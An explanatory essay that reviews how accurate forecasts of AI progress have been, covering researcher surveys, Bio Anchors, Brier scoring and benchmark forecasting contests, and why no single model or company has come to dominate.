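# How reliable forecasts of AI progress have been, and why no single model has taken over

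## How AI forecasts are made and scored, and what "one model" can mean

AI forecasting means predicting what artificial intelligence will be able to do, by when, and who will be ahead in building it. Researchers, professional forecasters, companies and commentators have made these forecasts since the 1950s, and enough recent ones have passed their target dates that anyone can check them against what happened. Some give a date for a distant goal, most often artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive work. Others give next year's score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks that researchers use to compare models. A third kind is about whether one kind of AI, one model or one company will displace the rest.

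### The early record

The best-known early forecast came from Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research. Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think Learn and Create Arrived* (2020) reprints the passage from their 1957 lecture. Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, would discover and prove an important new theorem, and would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. He also predicted that most theories in psychology would by then take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements about them. The chess prediction came true in 1997, about thirty years after the deadline, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. The music and psychology predictions are harder to score because Simon did not say which critics would judge the music or how to count the theories. In a later email exchange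 about where the chess forecast first appeared (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again. By contrast, AI Impacts' *Guide to pages on AI timeline predictions* lists a survey from the 1970s in which 67 researchers were not especially optimistic.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, made the first large attempt to study such forecasts together. They worked from 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI, and reduced each of the 95 to a single year. Of these, 34 put the event 16 to 25 years after the forecast, and 15 had already failed. Armstrong and Sotala also wrongly reported that experts' dates looked like everyone else's. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that they had mistaken a spreadsheet column recording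 how each person arrived at a date for one recording who was an expert. Both men accepted the correction. When Armstrong regrouped the data, 54% of forecasts from people working specifically on AGI fell 10 to 25 years ahead, against 27% of those from other AI researchers, though he called the data "incredibly sparse". Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) still repeated the original claim in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND. The collection is also biased. According to AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, people who volunteer a date in public give earlier ones than similar people who answer a survey.

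### Four ways of making a forecast

A survey asks many AI researchers the same questions and reports the median forecast, the middle value when the answers are put in order. This assumes that people who build AI know something about where it is going, which there is some reason to doubt. Armstrong and Sotala, drawing on the psychology of expert judgment, noted that experts do best on repeated tasks with quick feedback, but someone predicting when human-level AI will arrive gets no feedback at all. Wording also matters, since two descriptions of what sounds like much the same milestone can produce median answers decades apart.

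Forecasting contests and prediction markets reward people, in money or points, for being right. Entrants don't need to know much about AI. Many are generalists, and a few are superforecasters, people with a proven record of unusually accurate forecasts on general world events. The organisers assume that rewarding accuracy encourages honest work and that individual errors partly cancel when forecasts are pooled. Both assumptions seem safest for questions that close soon. A market on AGI ties up bettors' money for years. The platform also has to define AGI by a checkable test, and Sarma and colleagues point out that such a test tends to be easier to meet than the broader idea, which makes the predicted dates earlier. An example of a forecasting contest is the one on benchmark scores that Jacob Steinhardt's research group launched in 2021, which he reviewed in *AI Forecasting One Year In* (2022).

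Trend extrapolation extends a measured past rate of change. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, does this with the length of task that models can complete, which doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Calculation from inputs is a more elaborate version of this method. The forecaster projects computing power, spending and the efficiency of training methods, then works out when the total will pass some threshold, such as an estimate of the computation that a human brain performs. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Bio Anchors report is the leading example. Both methods assume that trends will continue, but calculation from inputs also assumes that the threshold is right, and estimates for the brain differ by orders of magnitude. Armstrong and Sotala had a more basic concern about arguments of the form "faster computers, hence AI". They distinguished grind, the fairly predictable progress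 that comes from hard work and money, from new ideas, whose timing is hard to predict. Such an argument therefore holds only if its author has shown that grind is enough to produce AI.

A written scenario tells a story in which one development leads to the next. *AI 2027* is the most discussed example. The story depends on every link between the steps holding. If it has five steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole story has about a 33% chance of coming true (0.8⁵). Even a sensible scenario will therefore probably fail as told, so a fair way to score one is to check the claims that have dates one at a time.

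The boundaries are loose in practice. Steinhardt's professional contestants, for instance, extrapolated trends and weighed expert opinion before they entered a number.

### Scoring

A forecast has to be precise before anyone can score it, and many are not. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for lessons in old forecasts that reached ten years or more ahead, and found that these were often too vague to judge.

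The usual measure for a yes-or-no question with a stated probability is the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If a forecaster gives 10% to an event that happens, the gap is 0.9 and the score is 0.81. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. Scores run from 0 for a perfect forecast to 1 for a perfectly wrong one, so lower is better. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) defines the score for a set of questions as the average. Some publications use the original formula from *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), which adds the squared gaps for "yes" and for "no" and so doubles every score. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's well-known forecasting studies do this too, according to *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022),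 so a 0.42 in those studies is a 0.21 on the scale used here.

Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau and wanted a rule that forecasters could not game by hedging. Squaring the gap achieves this. If a forecaster believes that the chance is p but states q, the score to expect is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecast does not affect the last term. The term before it is zero only when q equals p, so moving the forecast above or below that point makes the average score worse. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper.

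Under this formula, a forecaster who says 50% to every question scores 0.25, a baseline that is easy to beat when most answers are "no". If events of some type happen 30% of the time, a forecaster with no insight into individual cases can score 0.21 by saying 30% every time. A good average score may therefore mean only that the questions were easy.

If the forecaster who scored 0.81 is right about the odds, events to which she gives 10% will happen one time in ten. Over ten such questions she scores 0.81 once and 0.01 nine times, for an average of 0.09, while the colleague who always says 50% averages 0.25. She scored much worse than he did on the question with the surprising outcome. That outcome is some evidence for his forecast over hers, since the event was five times as likely on his view, but a good record on earlier questions can easily outweigh odds of five to one.

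A longer record makes it possible to check calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the predicted things happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster says things are 70% likely, they happen about 70% of the time. Calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful. In Prieto's example, someone who says "50%" about whether each randomly chosen stock will rise can be perfectly calibrated and never make any money. A useful forecaster also needs resolution, the ability to give high probabilities to things that happen and low ones to things that do not. The Brier score reflects both calibration and resolution.

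Prieto analyzed 743 scored predictions by staff of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Their average score was 0.217, and their calibration was reasonable except that events they gave more than a 90% chance happened only slightly more than half the time. Only eight forecasts were in that range, so the evidence of overconfidence there was weak. Small samples are a bigger problem for forecasts about AI. Few have come due, and they are not independent, because one advance in training can raise scores on several benchmarks in the same year, so five missed forecasts may reflect a single error.

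For questions with a numerical answer, contestants give a probability distribution, and the test of calibration is whether the result falls inside their 90% range about nine times in ten. After his contest's first year, Steinhardt found some results far outside the likely range and asked whether progress had been surprising or the forecasters bad. He compared the contestants with other people who had forecast the same mathematics benchmark, including a group he had hired separately for its good track record. Progress exceeded their forecasts too. This suggests that the year was surprising, although all the forecasters could have shared a blind spot.

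A forecast can be wrong about level, date or direction. An error of level is the wrong figure for a given day. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast was too high on a programming benchmark and too low on a cybersecurity one. An error of date is the right event at the wrong time, as with Simon's prediction of a computer chess champion. On a steady trend, each of these errors can be converted into the other. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every seven months, a forecast of twice the true length is seven months early. The conversion becomes unreliable near a benchmark's maximum, where scores barely move and a point or two can correspond to a year's difference in timing. An error of direction, such as expecting the gap between two companies to widen when it narrows, is more serious because changing the dates can't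 correct it.

### Three meanings of "one model"

People who predict that "one model will dominate" may mean any of three things. The first is that one kind of broadly trained AI will replace systems built for a single task. The second is that one all-purpose model will be the only one users need. The third is that one company will get so far ahead that others cannot catch up.

Suppose a hospital wants AI to read X-rays, write letters to patients and plan staff rotas, and broadly trained models have replaced purpose-built X-ray software and every other specialised system. The hospital still uses a large, expensive model for the X-rays and a small, cheap one for the letters, and buys them from two closely matched companies. In this case, a single general method has replaced the specialised ones, but the hospital still needs more than one model and no company leads.

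Imagine instead that the hospital gives all its work to one model and never needs another. Half a dozen companies sell a model that would do equally well, and weather services go on using systems built only to predict the weather. The single all-purpose model has arrived without a leading developer and without the end of specialised systems. (This depends on reading "everything" as everything that a given user does. If it meant every task anyone has, weather included, the all-purpose model would bring the single general method with it.)

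Or one company may be years ahead of all others at X-rays, letters and rotas, but sell a separately built product for each. It would then be the single leading developer, even though no one model handles all three tasks.

A product's brand name is not enough to establish that it runs on one model, because the product may use a router, which is software that decides which of several models answers a given request.

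### Convergence in performance

Rival models can also converge in performance, meaning they become about equally good. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the top models of four companies were within 25 points of each other on the Arena leaderboard, where people vote between two models' answers and the votes determine chess-style ratings. By the standard chess formula, a model with a 25-point lead wins about 54 votes in 100.

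Such closeness is evidence against a single leading developer, at least for the abilities that the votes reflect. It is compatible with a single general method, because the rivals may all be building the same kind of broadly trained model. It also does not show that one model is enough for everything, because two models with the same average can be good at different things. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) found roughly this pattern among large language models, the broadly trained text systems behind today's chatbots. Developers improved more in the abilities where they trailed their competitors, which narrowed the gaps, but their relative strengths continued to differ.

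Market share is a separate matter, since a company can keep most of its customers through habit or price after its rivals have caught up. *Strategic Competition* measured how usage was spread across developers on OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models. It used an "effective number" of developers, which is one divided by the sum of their squared shares. If four developers each have a quarter of the usage, the effective number is 4. If one has 70% and the other three have 10% each, it is about 1.9. Between January 2025 and August 2026, the effective number of developers rose 2.7-fold and the effective number of models rose 2.4-fold. OpenRouter attracts people who like to switch between models, so usage there is probably more spread out than elsewhere.

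Some convergence may be an artefact of the tests. A benchmark is saturated when models score so near its maximum that it no longer measures progress, and good models then get similar scores even if they still differ. Sarma and colleagues describe this on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 43% on it in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, after which many frontier models, the most capable of their time, scored in the high 80s. Sarma and colleagues leave open whether the models had truly become alike or their makers had all optimised for the same target. The Arena ratings have no maximum, so this kind of saturation cannot explain the close ratings that Stanford HAI reports, though voters may be unable to tell two very good answers apart.

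## Long-range dates for human-level AI: researcher surveys and Bio Anchors

The main modern forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive cannot be scored yet, because most of their central dates lie in the 2030s or later. Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's chief weaknesses. But we can already check the smaller predictions that researchers made alongside the dates, the inputs to the calculations, and how far the forecasters have since changed their answers.

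### Three surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace has led the largest surveys of AI researchers. The first, in spring 2016, went to 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 replied. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the results. A second survey in summer 2022 drew 738 responses. The third, in October 2023, went to people who had published at six venues and drew 2,778 responses, a response rate of 15%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported its results, and a 2025 journal version (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) combined the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

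The main question was when AI would reach "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This is stricter than most definitions of AGI, because "every task" includes surgery and house wiring as well as office work, and the machines must be cheaper. Respondents had to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

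Half of the respondents named the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level AI, and the other half gave the chance they saw by three fixed future years. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%. Commentators often call that year the median, though it is not the middle person's answer.

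| Survey | Every task: 10% chance by | Every task: 50% chance by | Every occupation: 10% chance by | Every occupation: 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

The 50% date for AI doing every task moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then came forward by thirteen years in the next fourteen months or so. The obvious explanation is the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 in that interval. A change in who answered probably doesn't explain the shift, since the 2023 respondents from the original two conferences gave much the same answers as everyone else. An intermediate survey also suggests that researchers' views had been stable until then. Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed machine learning researchers in late 2019 and reported a 50% date of 2060 in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). They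 also resurveyed some of the 2016 respondents, whose date had moved from 2062 to 2076, although the group was small and the change was not statistically significant.

The researchers surveyed in 2016 gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2025. It did not arrive, which is only very weak evidence about how good the forecast was.

The average forecast was stable, but respondents disagreed widely. In 2016, those with first degrees from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, while those with first degrees from North America expected it in 74. That gap is more than three times the size of the 2023 revision. Seniority and citation counts, which might have indicated who was better informed, did not predict respondents' forecasts.

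### Tasks, occupations and other wordings

In each survey a different and smaller group answered a question about occupations. It asked when developers would be able to build machines that do any job better than people and at lower cost. The two questions ought to have nearly the same answer. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every job. The occupations date nevertheless came out 77 years later in 2016, 104 years later in 2022 and 69 years later in 2023. (Only 97 people answered the occupations question in 2016, and the journal version gives that year's date as 2136 instead of 2138.)

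Grace and colleagues say they do not know why, but they suggest several possible reasons. People answering about occupations first had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking through these hard cases may have made automation seem slower. Only the tasks question included an instruction to assume that science would continue undisturbed. Some respondents may also have pictured employers actually replacing their staff, even though the instructions said to consider only what was feasible.

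The question's format also affected the forecasts. In 2023, people who named years for given probabilities put a 50% chance of AI being able to do every task 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for given years put it 34 years away. Neither format is known to be more accurate, so Grace and colleagues averaged the results.

I would not put much weight on any single date from these surveys. Anyone who quotes only 2047 leaves out 2116, the other answer from the same population. The change between surveys is more informative because the wording stayed the same. Between 2022 and 2023, the two dates moved earlier by 13 and 48 years, respectively.

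### Milestones that have come due

The surveys also asked about narrower tasks, and some of those forecasts can now be checked. The 2016 respondents expected AI to reach 20 of 32 milestones within ten years, a period that ended in mid-2026. In the 2023 survey, a task counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it in under a year.

The largest errors were in mathematics, where the forecasts were decades too late. In 2016 researchers gave AI a 50% chance of matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a university contest with very hard problems but known answers, by about 2050. Their 50% date for routinely proving theorems that a top journal would publish was about 2059. By 2023 researchers had moved the Putnam milestone to within ten years and publishable theorems to 2045, and they expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one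 of the Millennium Prize problems, by 2050. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers, the date for the famous problem slipped to about 2054, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, though Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. If the solution stands, the 2024 forecast was about 28 years too late.

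The exact wording leaves some room for argument. The milestone required an AI to solve a problem from a list "without more input from humans", and the one on publishable theorems also required it to think of the theorems. But Todd also reports that AI had solved hundreds of other open problems by October 2026. A date in the 2050s is too late on any reading, and systems that can solve open problems have clearly passed the level of a student contest.

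Researchers seem to have been especially poor at forecasting the automation of work like their own. When respondents to the 2023 survey were asked to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automatable, they most often named computer and mathematical jobs. In 2016, the 50% date for automating AI research was 80 to 124 years away, depending on where the respondents had studied.

School essays came early by a smaller margin. Researchers surveyed in 2016 expected that by 2026 AI could write a history essay that would earn high grades and pass plagiarism detectors, and ChatGPT was writing plausible ones soon after its release in late 2022. Laundry folding took longer than forecast. The 2016 respondents expected AI to match a clothing-shop employee's quality and speed by around the start of 2022, but researchers in 2023 still placed this in the future.

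Grace and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 milestones with the 2016 results and found that 15 had moved later by the newer surveys, while the date for high-level machine intelligence, which covers every task, had moved earlier. It's hard to see how one coherent view of AI progress could produce both changes. Respondents may have judged high-level machine intelligence by the general mood of the field and individual tasks by how many years away such things usually feel.

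### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Grace's surveys mostly reach new people each time. The Forecasting Research Institute began a panel in summer 2025 that surveys the same people repeatedly, so changes in the answers are more likely to reflect changes of mind. The panel includes AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and a sample of the public.

In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel again, as it had in the first round, how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. Panellists answered on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which closed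 about half of the gap between them in nine months. The public's average barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25. Among individual panellists, 74% stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% rose and 11% fell by more than a level.

Despite the title, the revision concerned AI's expected impact. The institute reports no earlier AGI date from the panel to compare with the new one. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The system may cost at most five times as much as human labour. The median expert saw an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panellists would agree that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median forecast was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

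The "if" makes a difference. Half of an 80% chance is 40%, so the experts' answers imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The overall chance reaches 50% only when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, and the experts' conditional chance does not reach 75% until 2065. Their date for even odds is therefore somewhere between 2050 and 2065, and not 2050 itself. (This treats the median answers to separate questions as one person's view, so it is only approximate.)

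The panel usually underestimated how fast AI would progress on questions that have since been resolved. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median forecast of the 339 experts was a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. An apparent solution came ten months after that report. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He says he had expected a wider gap between answering difficult problems with known solutions and having new ideas.

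He had also forecast that the best model would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, which was higher than most panellists' forecasts. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. The forecasters were more accurate about the wider economy. Most expected no large effect on GDP or employment by this point, and Todd finds that none has appeared.

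The spring 2026 round shows how quickly such forecasts can become outdated. Panellists predicted what METR's 80% time horizon would be at the end of the year. This is the length of software task that the best model can complete 80% of the time. It was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

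### When AI would match the forecasters

The panel also forecast when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a benchmark the institute runs. It scores AI systems' probabilities for real events and compares those scores with superforecasters' scores. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) quotes results from February 2026, in which the median superforecaster expected this to happen by 2028, the median expert by 2030, and the median member of the public by 2033.

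In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were probably as accurate as superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, scored so close to the superforecasters that a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 41% of the time if the two were equally accurate. It was also the first system to rank above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets.

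Drawing level does not count as winning, so the event the panel was asked about had not clearly happened by July. Even so, the experts' forecast of 2030 and the public's forecast of 2033 now look late. Linear extrapolation had done better. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported Brier scores of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters, with models improving by about 0.016 a year. At that rate, the gap of 0.020 would close in about a year and a quarter. The institute projected parity in late 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028.

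Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the parity result. Its main objection in *Not So Fast* is that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, in which superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers. AI systems now answer different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. The company also suspects that some systems copy prediction-market prices. When GPT-4.5 could see these prices, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them.

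These are good reasons to doubt that AI has become as capable as a team of superforecasters at their best. They matter less for scoring the panel, which was predicting a result on this benchmark, whose design was public. According to Good Judgment, many of those who gave early dates also argued that an AI win would mean little. The superforecasters' date was also the earliest of the three, although *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found superforecasters and domain experts about equally accurate overall on 38 questions.

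### How Bio Anchors calculated a date

Ajeya Cotra wrote Bio Anchors, the leading example of a forecast calculated from inputs, while she was a researcher at Open Philanthropy. It forecasts the arrival of "transformative AI", meaning AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution's. Later writers have often treated transformative AI as AGI.

The calculation starts with the amount of computation needed to train such a system. Nobody knew this, so Cotra used several guesses based on biology, the "anchors" of the title. One was the computation a human brain performs from birth to adulthood, and a much larger one was all the computation nervous systems performed during evolution. She weighted each guess by how plausible she found it.

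The next step is to project how much computation developers will have. In 2020 the largest training run, for GPT-3, used about 10²³ arithmetic operations. That number grows as companies spend more and as chips deliver more operations per dollar. Better training methods also reach the same performance with fewer operations. Multiplying the growth in operations by this gain in efficiency gives the growth in effective compute.

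The forecast date is the year in which effective compute reaches the requirement. If developers start with C₀ and effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, they reach a requirement R after t years, where

C₀ × gᵗ = R, so t = log(R / C₀) / log(g).

Suppose AGI needs 10³³ operations at 2020 efficiency. That is 10¹⁰ times GPT-3's total, which would take ten years to reach at tenfold annual growth. Repeating this calculation for each guess at the operations needed, and weighting the results, gives a distribution of dates. The midpoint of Cotra's distribution was in the early 2050s.

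### Which inputs held up

In a 2025 report card, John Crox used Epoch AI's data to compare the inputs to Bio Anchors with what happened. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* sets out the results. Cotra came close on the growth of spending and the falling price of computation, so she roughly anticipated the huge build-out of data centres. She did not account for training runs getting longer. Her serious error was in training efficiency, which grew by a factor of about 3.0 a year, while she had assumed about 1.3.

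Over five years, growth of 3.0 times a year multiplies efficiency by 243 (3.0⁵), while growth of 1.3 times a year multiplies it by about 3.7 (1.3⁵). By 2025 the same hardware could do about 65 times as much as the model projected. At 1.3 times a year, a 243-fold gain would have taken 21 years.

The effect on the date is smaller, because efficiency is only one part of the growth. By Epoch AI's figures, hardware grows 3.6 times a year, and combined with the efficiency gain, effective compute grows about 10.7 times a year. At that rate, developers in the example above would need just under ten years to reach 10³³ operations. If efficiency grew 1.3 times a year instead of 3.0, they would need about fifteen. The error shifts the date by more years if the requirement is higher, and also if hardware growth slows, because efficiency then has to supply more of the progress. Companies cannot multiply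 their spending every year for decades, so a forecast reaching into the 2050s is especially sensitive to the efficiency estimate.

The figure of 1.3 came mainly from one paper, in which Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown retrained six image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019 and measured how much computation each needed to match AlexNet, a landmark 2012 model. The newest needed about 1/44 as much as AlexNet. Across the six models, the computation required halved roughly every 16 months, meaning efficiency grew about 1.7-fold a year.

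The problem was that the target, matching AlexNet, was fixed. Later research found that measured efficiency gains can differ by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks. Matching AlexNet had become an easy task, and researchers had already found most of the large savings on it. Much more savings remained to be found at the frontier, where models were attempting things that no earlier model could do.

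Cotra then slowed the rate further, from 1.7 to 1.3, or a halving time of about 32 months. She reasoned that researchers can optimise directly for a narrow, well-defined benchmark, but not for a transformative system that nobody has built. Such a system might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. If she had kept the 16-month figure, her efficiency gain over five years would have been about 13-fold, still 18 times too low. Most of the 65-fold gap therefore came from the source of that figure, and her adjustment widened it by a factor of 3.6. Her argument might still hold for AGI, since the 3.0 figure describes existing frontier models.

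To her credit, she had been open about how little evidence supported this number. In the report she wrote that she had done "very little research" into trends in training efficiency, and had spent less time on this component than on any of the model's other three main components. She knew of only one other systematic attempt to measure such trends, an earlier paper by Katja Grace, and had chosen not to study it in detail. She expected many readers to want different assumptions. But the headline date was repeated much more widely than her caveat about its weakest input.

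### What the revisions can show

Tom Davidson's 2023 update of the model allowed for AI speeding up AI research, and its median date was 2043, ten years earlier than the original's. According to Astral Codex Ten, Crox found that Davidson had also underestimated the growth in training efficiency, so his earlier date did not come from correcting Cotra's main error. By 2022, Cotra had moved her own estimate to about 2040.

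Better inputs would still not settle the date, because the compute needed for AGI remains a guess. Developers could pass all of Cotra's thresholds without producing AGI, or produce it well below them. According to Astral Codex Ten, a date in the 2050s is no longer plausible, and the anchors fit AI's progress so far. But the first judgment rests on comparing one forecast with newer ones, and the second depends partly on how far AI seems to have left to go.

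Other models produced very different dates. Grace and colleagues summarise a comparison by Epoch AI in which Bio Anchors had a median of 2052, a model based on simulating whole brains had 2064, and one based on counting past research insights had a date after 3000. Forecasts based on judgment were closer together, between about 2039 and 2060. One of them, from the forecasting platform Metaculus, had moved earlier, from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 by 2025.

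80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed five types of expert and found that every group had moved its dates earlier in recent years, and that none seemed especially reliable. Their agreement is weaker evidence than independent agreement would be, because they all saw the same models come out and many read one another's work. The repeated shift toward earlier dates suggests a fault in the older forecasts. Someone who expects next year's evidence to make their date earlier should change it today, so a good forecaster's revisions should not keep going in the same direction. A few such revisions could still be bad luck, especially if a single surprise, such as the success of large language models, caused them all.

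## Two contests on AI test scores, 2021 to 2025

Forecasts of benchmark scores can be checked much sooner than forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive. Two contests collected such forecasts shortly before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, started one in 2021 with professional forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the other, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in 2022. Both included the MATH and MMLU benchmarks.

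### The benchmarks and the first contest

MATH is a set of high-school competition problems, none of them multiple choice, that Steinhardt's research group helped to create. In one of the easier problems, the solver must work out how many different pairs of marbles Tom can pick from one red, one green, one blue and three identical yellow ones (the answer is seven). In August 2021 the best model got 6.9% of the problems right, and Steinhardt thought most people would get fewer than half. At least one person had told his group that the dataset was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

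MMLU is an exam covering 57 subjects. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. A typical physics question is about the acceleration of a ball just after someone throws it downward, ignoring air resistance. The correct answer is 9.8 metres per second squared, the same as for a dropped ball.

Steinhardt ran his contest on Hypermind, a platform where professional forecasters compete for money. They gave probability distributions for the best score any AI system would have reached by June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025. The two other benchmarks test whether a model can recognise actions in short videos and whether an image classifier still works on pictures subtly altered to fool it. The prize pool was $5,000 per benchmark, or about $20 per question for each of the 60 to 70 entrants.

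### The first results

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The forecasters expected scores on MATH to rise by about 6 points in the first year, but they rose by 43. The forecasts were 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025, so scores reached roughly the 2025 level about three years early. In 2021, Steinhardt had been startled that the forecast for 2025 was as high as 52%.

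The record came from Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on mathematical text. Google published it on June 30, 2022, the day of the deadline. A day earlier the record was about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. Records jump whenever a company publishes a new model, so a single deadline is a noisy measure of how good a forecast was. But later scores show that the forecasters did underestimate progress. The Metaculus question *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset by 2025?* (Barnett, 2021) resolved at 94.8% in January 2025. The Hypermind forecast for six months after that had been 52%.

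The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges, MATH by a wide margin. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), many forecasters had thought a MATH score above 20% extremely unlikely. Samotsvety, the forecasting group that Steinhardt hired separately for about $2,500, had predicted the MATH score for 2026 rather than 2022. The 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast, so the group had given a higher score in 2026 only about a one-in-four chance.

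Some of the overconfidence may have come from Hypermind's software, which limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who had published his entries, thought there was a 40% chance that this limit was why the MMLU result fell outside his 90% range. But he was 90% sure that the MATH result, 50.3%, would have been above his 95th percentile even if he had been able to enter any distribution.

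Progress on the altered images was slower than the forecasters expected, so they did not underestimate progress on every benchmark. It is hard to conclude more than that from four benchmarks.

### The second year

Steinhardt believed, based only on his own surprise and some informal conversations, that most machine learning researchers would have done even worse than the professionals. No researchers had registered forecasts that he could check, so in July 2022 he published his own predictions for June 2023 in *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*, after a one-hour exercise with his research group.

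His method was mostly trend extrapolation with a discount. The best MATH score had been rising by about 2.9 points a month. Extending that for a year would give 85.1%, but on other benchmarks progress had usually slowed after an early leap. Steinhardt guessed that it would continue at 60% of the old speed:

50.3 + 12 × 2.9 × 0.6 ≈ 71%.

For MMLU, he first estimated what existing models could score if their strengths were combined. DeepMind's Chinchilla held the record of 67.5%, but Minerva was far better at the 19 science and mathematics subjects. A model that matched the better of the two in every subject would score about 74.2%. Few-shot scores, from models shown only a handful of example questions, had been rising by 1.2 points a month. At three-quarters of that rate, another year would add 10.8 points and bring the score to 85%. He also allowed for other possibilities, including a 12%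 chance of no significant progress on MATH.

The table compares the median forecasts for June 2023 as they stood in July 2022.

| Forecaster | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Hypermind | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Steinhardt | about 73% | about 83% |
| Metaculus crowd | 74% | about 83% |
| Result | 69.6% | 86.4% |

Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) reports that the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, both well within the range he expected. He judged that the Metaculus crowd had done slightly better. Hypermind's MATH forecast was good, with the result inside a fairly narrow distribution, but its MMLU forecast failed badly for the second year running. This miss was more avoidable than the earlier ones because Hypermind's median was below the 74.2% that existing techniques could already reach, and Steinhardt had pointed this out publicly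 about a month before the forecasts closed.

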